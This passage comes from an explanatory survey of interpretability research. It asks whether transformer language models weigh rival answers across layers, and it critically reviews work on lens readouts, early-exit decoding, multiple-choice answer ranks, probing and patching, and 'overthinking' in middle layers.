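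If the word comes from the offset, there may be nothing in the state corresponding to it that could be edited. The offset $b_\ell$ is part of the lens, not the model, so an experimenter could change it to make the lens print "of" without changing the model's output.

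## Stopping a model early: does a prediction exist before the last layer

An ordinary model never stops at a middle layer, so a readout from there is hypothetical. But engineers have built models that stop partway to save time and output the word the current layer gives. This technique, called early exit, often reduces accuracy only slightly, so for many words the answer must be available well before the last layer. That leaves open whether the early answer was selected over competing words.

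### One estimate, many small corrections

Early exit makes sense if a network keeps one running estimate of its answer and each layer nudges that estimate towards its final form. Researchers call this iterative inference. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a precise form for image classifiers whose layers, like a transformer's, add updates to a running sum. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. If the updates $F_j$ are small, the final loss is approximately

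$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

The fraction is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the left side, which it can do by making every product in the sum negative. Each layer then moves the state in a direction that reduces the loss.

In classifiers of small photographs, the updates pointed against the gradient, most clearly in the later layers. In two of the four designs, removing the first few layers ruined accuracy, while removing most of the later ones barely changed it. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early layers tend to build new representations and later layers refine them. Much of the refinement affected borderline images, where shifting the probability by less than 10 percentage points would change the answer.

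Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on the language model Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the update opposed the gradient at least 95 percent of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but that is far more than chance would produce, since only 5 percent of pairs of random vectors with the same number of entries had a cosine below −0.0006. Even at 0.05, only 0.25 percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers reliably reduce the error, but most of each update could be doing something else, such as storing information for later positions.

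The other evidence is that readouts converge smoothly and that models tolerate missing layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's predictions improved steadily with depth. However, they averaged over many texts, and the average can improve smoothly even if the readout for each text jumps abruptly, as long as the jumps come at different layers. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) studied questions whose answer was in one of several documents, and often found a gap between the layer where the correct token first ranked top and the layer from which it stayed top. The gap was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt.

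Belrose and colleagues also deleted Pythia's layers one at a time, and only deleting the first did serious damage. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites similar results from other groups that skipped layers or swapped neighbouring ones. One group removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although its performance on mathematics fell. This tolerance would make sense if layers made small corrections to a shared estimate, or if two layers did the same job and either could make up for the loss of the other.

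### How a model stops early

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, built an early-exit system known as CALM on Google's T5 model. For each new word it works as follows:

1. It computes one layer and decodes the result into probabilities for the next word.
2. It calculates a confidence score. The version that saved the most layers used the gap between the two highest probabilities.
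3. If the score reaches a threshold, it outputs the top word and skips the remaining layers. If not, it computes another layer and checks again.
4. It copies the last state it computed into the skipped layers, because the attention for later words needs a state there.

Suppose the text so far is "the concert was" and layer 2 gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.5 and "long" 0.4. The gap is 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.6 the system continues to layer 3. If layer 3 gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the gap is 0.7, so the system stops and outputs "wonderful". CALM can also lower the threshold as the text gets longer, because a wrong word near the start affects everything after it.

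Schuster and colleagues tested how much computation an ideal stopping rule could save by letting the model exit at the first layer whose top word matched the full model's choice. On news summaries, it used an average of 1.53 of the 8 layers and scored 38.24 for overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

A practical rule for stopping early can't depend on the full model's final word, so Schuster and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the output within a set distance of the full model's, with 95 percent confidence. Under a strict limit, the system used 5.73 layers on average and ran 1.41 times as fast as the full model. Under a looser limit, it used 2.62 layers and ran 2.57 times as fast.

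In most current models, the answer would be available later than these figures suggest. T5 has two stacks of layers. The first processes the whole article, and the second generates the summary. Only the second stack can exit early, and it can use the fully processed article from layer 1 onward. GPT-2, Llama and Pythia use a single stack both to process the input and to generate text.

*River-LLM* (2026) applies early exit to a single-stack model, Llama 3.2 1B, with specially trained exit layers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the exit layer separately for each token gave a theoretical speedup of 3.3 times with a 6 percent drop in accuracy. This speedup is calculated as if deciding when to exit and filling in the missing states took no time. According to the paper, the speedups expected from early exit often don't appear in practice.

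### Real outputs and hypothetical ones

CALM's middle layers produce real predictions because its training scored every layer's output. Each layer had its own loss, with weights rising from 1/36 for the first layer to 8/36 for the eighth. For example, training corrected layer 2 when it gave the wrong word. When CALM exits at layer 2, that layer's word goes into the text and affects every word that follows.

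Ordinary training evaluates only the last layer's output, and the later layers always run. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether models trained this way could still exit early. The model exited once a layer's scores for all tokens were similar enough to the final layer's scores, which a real early-exit rule would not have access to. They then looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most 5 points of accuracy.

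| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Even the best result is far below the roughly 80 percent that CALM's ideal rule skipped. But that rule required only the top word to match the last layer's, while Wei and colleagues required the whole list of scores to be similar. An ordinary model's readout may have the right word on top long before the other scores approach their final values. So the table shows that these models' middle states are poor substitutes for the last one, but not that they lack the answer.

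More training seems to make the middle layers less like the output. In Pythia 12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final layers as training went on. In Qwen3-4B, the version trained to follow instructions reached its final scores at a later layer than the base version. Larger models within a family were usually better suited to early exit, which Wei and colleagues attribute to greater redundancy between layers.

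So "the prediction at layer 20" means different things in the two kinds of model. In CALM it is a word that the system can output and has been trained to predict correctly, while in an ordinary model it is the word a decoder produces from a state that was never trained to be decoded.

### Whether later layers respond to one another

If the right word often ranks first early, the remaining layers might be comparing it with alternatives. Csordás and colleagues tested what these layers do by skipping them one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They measured how much each skip changed the updates of all later layers and how much it changed the output.

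Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though it affected the current output about as much. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text, those in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few at the top. The logit lens's readouts also began to approach the final output at about the halfway point. The researchers concluded that the second half adjusts the probabilities of the current word and does not compute results for other layers to build on.

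In samples of 20 questions per level, they also found no sign that harder mathematics or more reasoning steps moved the computation to later layers. In a separate test, they predicted the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers.

If a model deliberates by comparing answers over several layers, later layers must respond to what earlier ones wrote. For example, if layer 50 strengthens "Rome" and layer 60 compares it with "Paris", removing layer 50 should change what layer 60 does. The small changes that Csordás and colleagues measured are evidence against such a comparison in the second half of the model's layers, especially since they recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts.

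Their measure covers a layer's whole update, so it could miss a small adjustment that affects only one rival word but still decides the output. A comparison could also happen within a single layer or in the first half of the model, where layers do depend on each other.

### First place settles before second

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, reported a pattern that seems to show a model processing its candidates one by one. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL at about 60,000 positions in news articles. For each rank, they recorded the layer after which the token at that rank stopped changing. On average, the top five tokens settled in order of rank, starting with the first. An image classifier showed the same order, and a speech recognizer showed it for the first three ranks.

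They propose that the model determines the top token first, then the second, and so on, as separate tasks. A simple classifier predicted from a state which rank the model was supposedly working on, and its accuracy was 91.4 percent, compared with 20 percent by chance.

But the order also appeared in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. The classifier reached 86.1 percent accuracy on that model, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Lioubashevski and colleagues infer that the order comes from the transformer architecture. If so, it can't be evidence that the model learned a procedure for weighing words.

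Part of the order in which ranks settle follows from how ranks work. When the second-place token overtakes the first, both places change at once, so second place can rarely settle before first. The researchers counted ties as disagreements with the predicted order, which removes some of this effect. But their significance test compared the data with random shuffles of the settling layers, which break the link between neighbouring ranks.

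The gaps between scores also make the ranks settle in order, even though nothing works through them in order. Among the largest of many random scores, the average gap between first and second place is about twice the gap between second and third and three times the gap between third and fourth. Suppose the gaps are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, and the changes that later layers can still make to any gap shrink with depth. First place is settled once those changes are smaller than 1, second place once they are smaller than 0.5, and third place once they are smaller than 0.33.

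Lioubashevski and colleagues also tested their account with an intervention. They paired positions in the same text where the model made the same final choice but settled on it at different layers. In one pair, the model settled on "artist" at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When they inserted the layer 25 state from "wanted" into the run for "the", "artist" was the top prediction from the next layer onward. States from before the settling layer almost never had this effect. The researchers interpret this sharp difference as evidence of a switch that moves the model on to the next token.

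However, the transplant replaces the entire state. If "artist" leads in the transplanted state and kept its lead in the original run, it will probably keep its lead in the new run, since the same layers process the state in nearly the same context. The top token of a state from before the settling layer would probably still change, as it did originally. The experiment would therefore show a sharp difference whether or not there is a switch.

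The sharpness also does not refute iterative inference, although Lioubashevski and colleagues suggest it might. Even when two scores cross gradually, their ranks swap all at once.

The lower ranks are also informative, since a second-ranked token that settles early is more likely to be a good continuation. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, the second was correct 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 percent of the time if it settled only in the last layer. But once the top token has settled, reordering the tokens below it can affect the output only if the system picks at random from the probabilities, as many chatbots do.

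### When two decoders disagree

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, decodes a state by copying it into a second run of a model, on a prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. The layers of the second run do the decoding in place of a lens.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens on models that write out their reasoning. It checked whether each method found the correct final answer in the model's state at the end of each written step. Over 8,864 steps from three models, the methods agreed 75.6 percent of the time at middle depth. In the other 24.4 percent, only Patchscopes found the answer.

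Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some answers but rarely shows one that isn't there. The numbers support this less strongly than they appear to, because agreement includes steps where neither method found the answer. A logit lens that never found an answer at middle depth would give the same result, with 75.6 percent agreement and only Patchscopes finding the answer in every disagreement. This is a realistic possibility because in Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80 percent of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13 percent of layers, which left little for the lens to find at middle depth.

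The disagreements have two plausible explanations. The state may contain the answer in a form that later layers can decode but the unembedding can't. Or the state may contain only the information needed to compute the answer, and the second run computes it, so Patchscopes would output an answer that the original run had not yet reached. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could give Patchscopes states that contain this information but not the answer, and count how often it produces the answer.

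At the last layer, the logit lens matches the model's actual next token more than 99 percent of the time, yet its agreement with Patchscopes was no higher, at 74.7 percent. So most of these disagreements can't come from the logit lens misreading the next token. Patchscopes may be detecting an answer that the model writes only later, or computing one itself.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the answer's direction affects the output. They subtracted it from the state and checked how often the final answer switched between right and wrong. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a planning task, where 55 percent of 20 answers switched after an edit at 86 percent of the model's depth. On the same task, an edit at half depth switched 10 percent. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers tried four edit strengths and reported the one that most changed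 the answer's probability. At strengths above 1, the edit reverses the direction rather than just removing it, and some outputs broke down into repeated fragments. The answer direction probably matters in the late layers, but this is weak evidence that the model was using the answer at half depth.

### Why an early answer need not have beaten a rival

When a model gives the same word at layer 3 as at layer 8, the information needed to choose that word was already readable at layer 3. This agreement doesn't show whether the model considered the second word on the list. In the concert example, layer 2 gave "wonderful" 50 percent and "long" 40 percent. A table of how often each word follows "the concert was" could contain the same two numbers, and CALM's exit rule could be applied to it, but nobody would say that the table weighed "long" and rejected it. The model's 40 percent might simply mean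 that "long" is a common continuation.

CALM's rule compares the top two words, and the result can affect the output because running another layer may change which word ranks first. The whole system therefore meets the functional definition of deliberation in a minimal sense. But engineers added this rule to the model, and it determines only whether to keep computing. Whenever the system stops, it outputs the top-ranked word. An ordinary model has no such rule, so the comparison isn't evidence about what happens inside one.

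To distinguish weighing from uncertainty, an experimenter would have to change the strength of "long" and check whether later layers process "wonderful" differently. Early exit can't show this because it removes all the later layers at once.

Stopping a model early can still show where to look for deliberation. If the model produces the same word with and without its last five layers, it didn't need any comparison in those layers to choose that word. CALM's ideal rule suggests that this is true of most words in a news summary, at least for T5. Any late comparison that decides the output must involve the remaining words, where the early readout and the final answer differ.

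## Answer letters changing places in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are useful for studying whether later layers compare rival answers, because the experimenter knows the candidates in advance. The prompt lists four options and the model replies with one letter, so the experimenter can use a lens to track A, B, C and D from layer to layer.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* did this with the tuned lens on four tasks, including MMLU and classifying sentences as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples. The permitted answers usually rose to the top of the readout within the first half of the model, then changed places in later layers. The paper calls the first phase option-collection and the second option-reasoning, and describes the model in the second phase as one that "deliberates between the valid options".

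### Four letters in a near-tie

The evidence for the second phase is the mean rank of each answer over many questions. In Pythia-6.9B on MMLU, the letter with the best mean rank kept changing, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" had the best mean rank until the last layer. Other models had similar biases, and GPT2-XL had extreme ones.

Averages like these show little about how a model chooses among the options on a given question. Suppose each letter is the right answer equally often. If the later layers changed the rankings based on the content of each question's options, A would rise on some questions and fall on others, and its average rank would stay level with the other letters'. An average drift towards A must come from something that affects the questions in general, such as a tendency to answer A.

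The letters can also keep switching places without the model comparing the answers. If a layer's state reveals only that an answer letter comes next, the tuned lens should give each of the four letters about 25 percent. A tiny change between layers is then enough to swap two letters' ranks, for example if A falls from 25.1 to 24.9 percent and B rises from 24.9 to 25.1.

### A sentiment label in reply to an MMLU question

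The paper also includes a causal test that doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers ran a model on the sentiment task and took the vector at the position where it produces its answer. They then inserted this vector at the same layer in a run on an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters when the vector was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted at a late layer.

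This is good evidence for two phases. After an early insertion, the remaining layers can still use attention to detect that the MMLU prompt requires a letter. After a late insertion, the vector already determines the kind of answer, and the remaining layers don't correct it.

But the test records only whether the output is a letter or a sentiment label, not which letter or label. The result would be the same for a model that always answered A once it recognized the format, or for one that looked up the right answer in one step without representing the other options.

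The lens and the intervention also give different results for one of the four models. The paper places the transition at the first layer where the lens's top four tokens are exactly A, B, C and D or, on the sentiment task, its top two are "positive" and "negative". This matched the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but put the transition too late in Llama3-8B. Around that point, Llama3-8B's top four tokens included only three of the letters, sometimes with one in lowercase, and on the sentiment task "neutral" ranked highly although it wasn't an option. In the paper's printed example, "positive" ranked first from layer 19, and "neutral" ranked second at layers 27 and 28. If the model were choosing between the two permitted labels at those layers, we would expect "negative" to rank second.

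### Ranks no better than a shuffle

If the letters really compete over many layers, the one in front halfway through should win more often than the others. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, collected the numbers needed to check this. They applied the logit lens to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets, and ranked the four letters only against each other. For each model they looked for the layer at which the mean rank of its eventual answer improved most, and they named it the hard decision layer. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge:

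| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Rank of eventual answer before | Rank at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 | 1.52 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 | 1.36 |

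For Qwen, Llama and Granite, accuracy before the layer was between 0.23 and 0.32 on all four datasets. Guessing gives 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.04 for 100 questions, so these readouts were about as accurate as guessing.

The ranks allow a more direct check, because they follow the letter that the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct. If the four letters were in random order, that letter would be equally likely to have rank 1, 2, 3 or 4. Its mean rank and standard deviation would be

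$$\mu = \frac{1+2+3+4}{4} = 2.5 \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1.5^2+0.5^2+0.5^2+1.5^2}{4}} = \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$$

For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the values one layer before the jump were 2.52 and 1.17. The average of 100 random ranks has a standard error of 0.11, and nine of the twelve means for Qwen, Llama and Granite are within two standard errors of 2.5. In those cases, the order of the letters just before the jump barely predicts which one will win. The earlier changes of rank therefore can't have gradually produced the winner, at least not in a way that the logit lens can detect.

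The other three means, between 2.11 and 2.22, all come from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions on which these models' final accuracy was only 0.32 to 0.41. When a model can't work out the answer, its early readout and its final choice may both favour the same letter, whatever the question, which could explain these means. Accuracy before the layer was no better than chance on SuperGPQA either.

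Mistral is an exception, because its early order of letters carries some information about the outcome. Before the jump, its eventual answer had a mean rank of 1.86 to 2.09, and its accuracy had already reached 0.38 on one dataset and 0.45 on another.

The jump calls for some caution because Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal chose each layer for having the steepest change. The eventual answer has rank 1 at the last layer by definition, so a letter that starts near 2.5 must climb about 1.5 places along the way. Noise also adds to the jump. With 100 questions, if every layer shuffled the letters at random, the largest of 39 steps would average about a third of a place.

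Qwen's jump on CommonsenseQA is far larger than that, at 1.41 of the 1.42 places available. Llama on MMLU-Pro climbs only 0.75 of 1.72 places at its chosen layer, and Granite on SuperGPQA climbs 0.38, which is close to what noise could produce. The term "hard decision" describes Qwen's result well but Granite's poorly.

The layer where the change is steepest varies less than the steepness itself. In Qwen and Llama, it was the same layer with three, four or five options. Fine-tuning didn't shift it either, except for Llama on SuperGPQA, where the steepest change was at layer 23 in the unmodified model and at the usual layer 18 in the fine-tuned one.

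### Choosing an option before choosing a letter

A model could compare "yellow" with "grey" and attach a letter only at the end, in which case tracking the letters would miss the comparison. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they tracked only the standard labels and would have missed an answer that appeared in the middle layers as "b" or "second". In their results on QASC, whose questions require combining two or more facts, Llama's accuracy before layer 18 was 0.28 with the labels A to D, but 0.43 with 1 to 4 and 0.42 with Roman numerals. Some information about the answer was therefore available before the jump, and tracking the letters missed most of it.

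Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found that the state can determine the answer before a lens can read the letter. They gave a model the same question twice, with the right option in a different place each time, and copied the vector at the last position from one run into the other. In one task that needed no prior knowledge, the prompt stated that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is, and listed four colours.

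In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, the vector from layer 24 was enough to switch the answer. But the logit lens showed the largest increases in the letter's score later, at layers 26 and 29. Most of the effect at layer 24 came from a single attention head, one of 32 units in that layer that carry information from earlier positions.

This would explain why the letters' ranks change so abruptly. Until an attention head copies the result from earlier in the text, the last position may contain little more than the expected format, so the letters' order would be close to random. After that, later layers mainly raise the score of the chosen letter. The two papers used different models for these measurements, so the explanation still needs to be tested on a single model.

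When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the readouts of Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at first ranked A, B, C and D highly, although the prompt didn't use those letters as labels. The readouts switched abruptly to the listed letters at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Since A to D weren't available answers, their high ranks can't mean that the model was weighing them as options for that question.

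In a further patching experiment, the right option kept its place and only the labels changed, from letters to numbers. The decisive layer in Olmo was then 29 instead of 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may supply the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, a readout that moves from "B" to "Z" could look like a change of mind even though the model had selected the second option throughout.

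*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this division between position and label directly. Suppose the right answer is second in one prompt, under the label B, and third in another, under K. Copying only the position from the other prompt into the first should make the model answer C, the first prompt's third label, while copying only the label should make it answer K.

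At each model's best layer, a method trained to find the relevant directions produced the predicted answer 84 to 100 percent of the time for position and 94 to 100 percent for the label. The tests used only questions that the models answered correctly. They are strong evidence that the models use the position as an intermediate step. But *MIB* deliberately leaves open how the model finds the position, so the model could still compare the options at an earlier stage to choose among them.

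### Where the model evaluates the options

Each position in these models can draw only on the text before it. When a model reads option A, it can't yet compare it with B, C or D, so its first assessment of A has to rest on the question alone. The model can't start comparing all four options until it reaches D.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for such assessments in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector, on the states at the line break after each option. The probes could predict whether the preceding option was correct. Probes trained on school science questions also separated right from wrong options perfectly in a colour-copying task, from the middle layers onward.

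Right after the last option, another probe could identify the option the model would select. To test whether the probe was detecting that option's letter or its position in the list, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels and left the options in order. At the line break, the probe still identified the option's position but not its new letter. At the opening bracket just before the answer, the pattern was reversed in the late layers. The model apparently selects an option first and finds its letter later.

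To test whether the model uses the early winner signal, they copied it between two prompts with different correct letters. They measured the effect as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the score of the first prompt's correct letter in that prompt's own run (clean), in the other prompt's run (corrupt) and in the edited run (patched). A value of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the score. At the line break after the last option, the value was close to 0, and it rose sharply only at the final bracket. The early signal identifies the winner, but changing it at that position doesn't change the answer. The model may keep the information it uses somewhere else, such as at the options themselves.

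Edits to the options' individual scores support that possibility. Wong and colleagues copied the component that the correctness probe reads, matching options by letter. The correct letter differed between the prompts, so this in effect swapped the scores of a right and a wrong option. Faithfulness was 0.75 and 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 and 0.45 in Qwen, depending on whether the prompts differed in option order or labels. When they matched options by content, the effect was close to zero in three of four cases and negative in the fourth.

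They interpret this contrast as a sign that the score is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that matching by content gives each option roughly the score it already had, so there is no reason to expect the answer to change. On this reading, the experiment shows that later computation uses the scores of individual options.

This is closer to deliberation than anything in the letter readouts. The model represents several options, and changing their scores changes the output. It remains unclear whether the model compares the scores. Attention could compare them, because the weights a head gives to earlier positions add up to one, so more weight on one option leaves less for the rest. But the model could also classify each option as right or wrong separately, then output the position of the one it classified as right.

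Exchanging two options' scores can't show whether the model compares them or checks each against a fixed threshold, because the exchange raises one score and lowers the other. A better experiment would raise a wrong option's score in small steps while keeping the right option's score fixed. If the model compares the scores, the answer should switch when the wrong option's score passes the right one's, so a higher score for the right option should require a larger increase. If each option only has to pass a fixed threshold, the right option's score shouldn't affect the increase needed.

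### Looking for a comparison stage

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) proposes that the comparison is visible in the geometry of the whole prompt. Eliasof measured how strongly the vectors at each pair of positions vary together in each layer. In 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the vectors first collapsed towards a few shared directions and later spread out again. In the later phase, the positions within the options and the surrounding text varied together in patterns that differed between kinds of task. Eliasof calls this "compress-then-compare".

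One of its controls casts doubt on the second half of that name. In three models, Eliasof kept the text and options the same but replaced the instruction to select an answer with one to inspect the options neutrally. The late rise in covariance between options was almost as large (difference 0.048, 95 percent confidence interval −0.018 to 0.162). Replacing the options with placeholders did reduce the rise, so the pattern depends on what the options contain, but there is no clear sign that it depends on having to choose. A model might compare options without being asked, but covariance alone can't show this, because any shared content can make two vectors vary together.

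Eliasof also replaced one option with another of the same length and copied only the new option's vectors into the original run. When the vectors were copied in the compressed region, the new option became the model's first choice in about one in ten cases. An option's vectors can therefore affect which option the model prefers.

But Eliasof measured preference by the probability of each option's full text as a continuation of the prompt. Language models often repeat text from their context, so inserting an option's vectors could make that text more likely even if the model doesn't compare the options. The reported margin is the new option's score minus the best score among the original options. It can rise because the new option's score rises or because the best original score falls, so it can't show whether strengthening one option weakens the others.

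## Right answers that appear in the middle and are then lost

Sometimes a middle layer decodes to the right answer but the last layer gives a wrong one. Researchers call this overthinking, a word also used for needlessly long written reasoning. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) distinguishes length from depth, which it measures by how late in a single pass each token's readout comes close to the last layer's.

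A right answer that appears in the middle layers and is then lost is the readout pattern that looks most like a model considering an answer and rejecting it, but two other explanations involve no rejection. The early readout may be a default, such as the word that usually goes with a question, which appears before the last position has taken in the misleading part of the prompt. Or separate parts of the model may add to the scores of different answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. Both explanations could be true at once.

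### Seven attempts at each picture

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, studied this pattern in image classifiers. They attached six small classifiers at different depths of a trained network and trained each one to label images from what the network had computed up to that point. One network, VGG-16, chose the right label out of 200 for 59 percent of its test images. For 75 percent of the images, at least one of the seven classifiers (the six added ones and the network's own) was right. So for about 16 percent, an earlier classifier was right but the network's final answer was wrong. Across networks and datasets, this happened in up to half of all errors.

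The 75 percent figure is generous because it gives the network seven attempts at each image. Seven classifiers that make different mistakes will often include one that is right, even if none is more accurate than the final one. The internal classifiers also gave the lost answers an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. Stopping at the first confident classifier raised VGG-16's accuracy only from 58.6 to 60.4 percent.

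Kaya and colleagues also describe a case where the cause is known. They tested a network trained to label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87 percent of the time, the fifth 76 percent, the sixth 38 percent and the final one 12 percent. The later layers overrode correct answers because training had made them respond to the square, which doesn't require them to evaluate the earlier answer.

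### Worked examples with the wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the same pattern in language models. Their prompts contained up to 40 short texts, each followed by its label, and then a new text to classify. In one version, all the labels were right. In another, the researchers swapped the labels consistently, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport" and every sport "animal".

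The study covered 11 models and 14 datasets, ranging from film reviews to news topics. After 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct labels. It increasingly chose the label that the swapped scheme called for. A model that learned this scheme perfectly would score zero, even though its answers would in one sense be correct continuations of the prompt.

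Accuracy measured with the logit lens was about the same in the early layers whether the prompt's examples were right or wrong. From what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer onward, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. Decoding GPT-J at layer 16 gave better answers than the full model on all but one dataset, and decoding Llama 2 7B at layer 19 did so on all 14.

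A constant bias toward one label can't explain this result. For tasks with two labels, Halawi and colleagues counted the right label as chosen only if its probability was above that label's median over the dataset, which cancels such a bias. Belrose and colleagues later saw the same pattern with the tuned lens. The pattern does depend on the wording, though, as accuracy rose and then fell for ten of 15 phrasings of one film-review task.

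To find out which parts of the late layers were responsible, Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of different parts to zero. The table gives accuracy with swapped labels, averaged over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
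| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered ten points, as much as removing the late layers, and lost only one point when the examples were correct. Removing the MLPs, the small networks that work on each position separately, had almost no effect. The harm in GPT-J therefore comes from information that late layers retrieve from the examples rather than from further processing of the answer at the last position. The effect is smaller in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX.

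With swapped labels, GPT-J reached only 48 percent accuracy even without its late layers, compared with 66 percent for the full model with correct labels. So for many of the texts, no right answer appeared in the middle layers.

### Five heads that copy labels

Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads look for earlier examples of the same class as the new text and copy their labels. They scored each head $h$ by how much of its attention goes to such labels:

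$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\ne c(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new text, $c(x)$ is its true class, $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. If the new text is "beet" and there are three labels, a head that puts 60 percent of its attention on labels that follow vegetables and 10 percent on labels that follow other words scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55.

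Setting five of GPT-J's heads to zero closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between right and swapped labels on the 14 real datasets, and lowered accuracy with right labels by about one point. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads, about 1 percent of the total, were chosen because they had the highest scores on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. Since none of the real datasets were used to choose them, the result is good evidence that these heads copy labels in general.

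The results are less consistent for other kinds of misleading prompts. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the five heads closed 15 percent of the gap on average, but on one dataset of sentence pairs it widened the gap by 20 percent. Halawi and colleagues add that setting heads to zero may cause part of the remaining gap by damaging the model.

They also applied the logit lens to the outputs of the five heads. On the toy dataset, the heads raised the swapped label's score by 6.5 relative to the right label's. The average for 100 sets of five random heads was −0.04. Because these figures measure only the difference between the two scores, they don't show whether the heads lower the right label's score or only raise the swapped label's.

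### Newer models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper loss in models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The prompt gives eight examples, all labeled "cat", and then describes a dog. In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly every description at layers 9 to 11, and for none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it.

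But Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a state that favoured "dog" over "cat" whatever the text described would also score 100 percent. This is a serious possibility because the comparison prompts, which had equal numbers of "dog" and "cat" labels, also scored about 100 percent at layers 9 to 11, before ending at 49 percent. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt controls for any bias in the lens, but a constant preference for "dog" would raise the scores for both. Scoring descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether the state favours "dog" regardless of the text.

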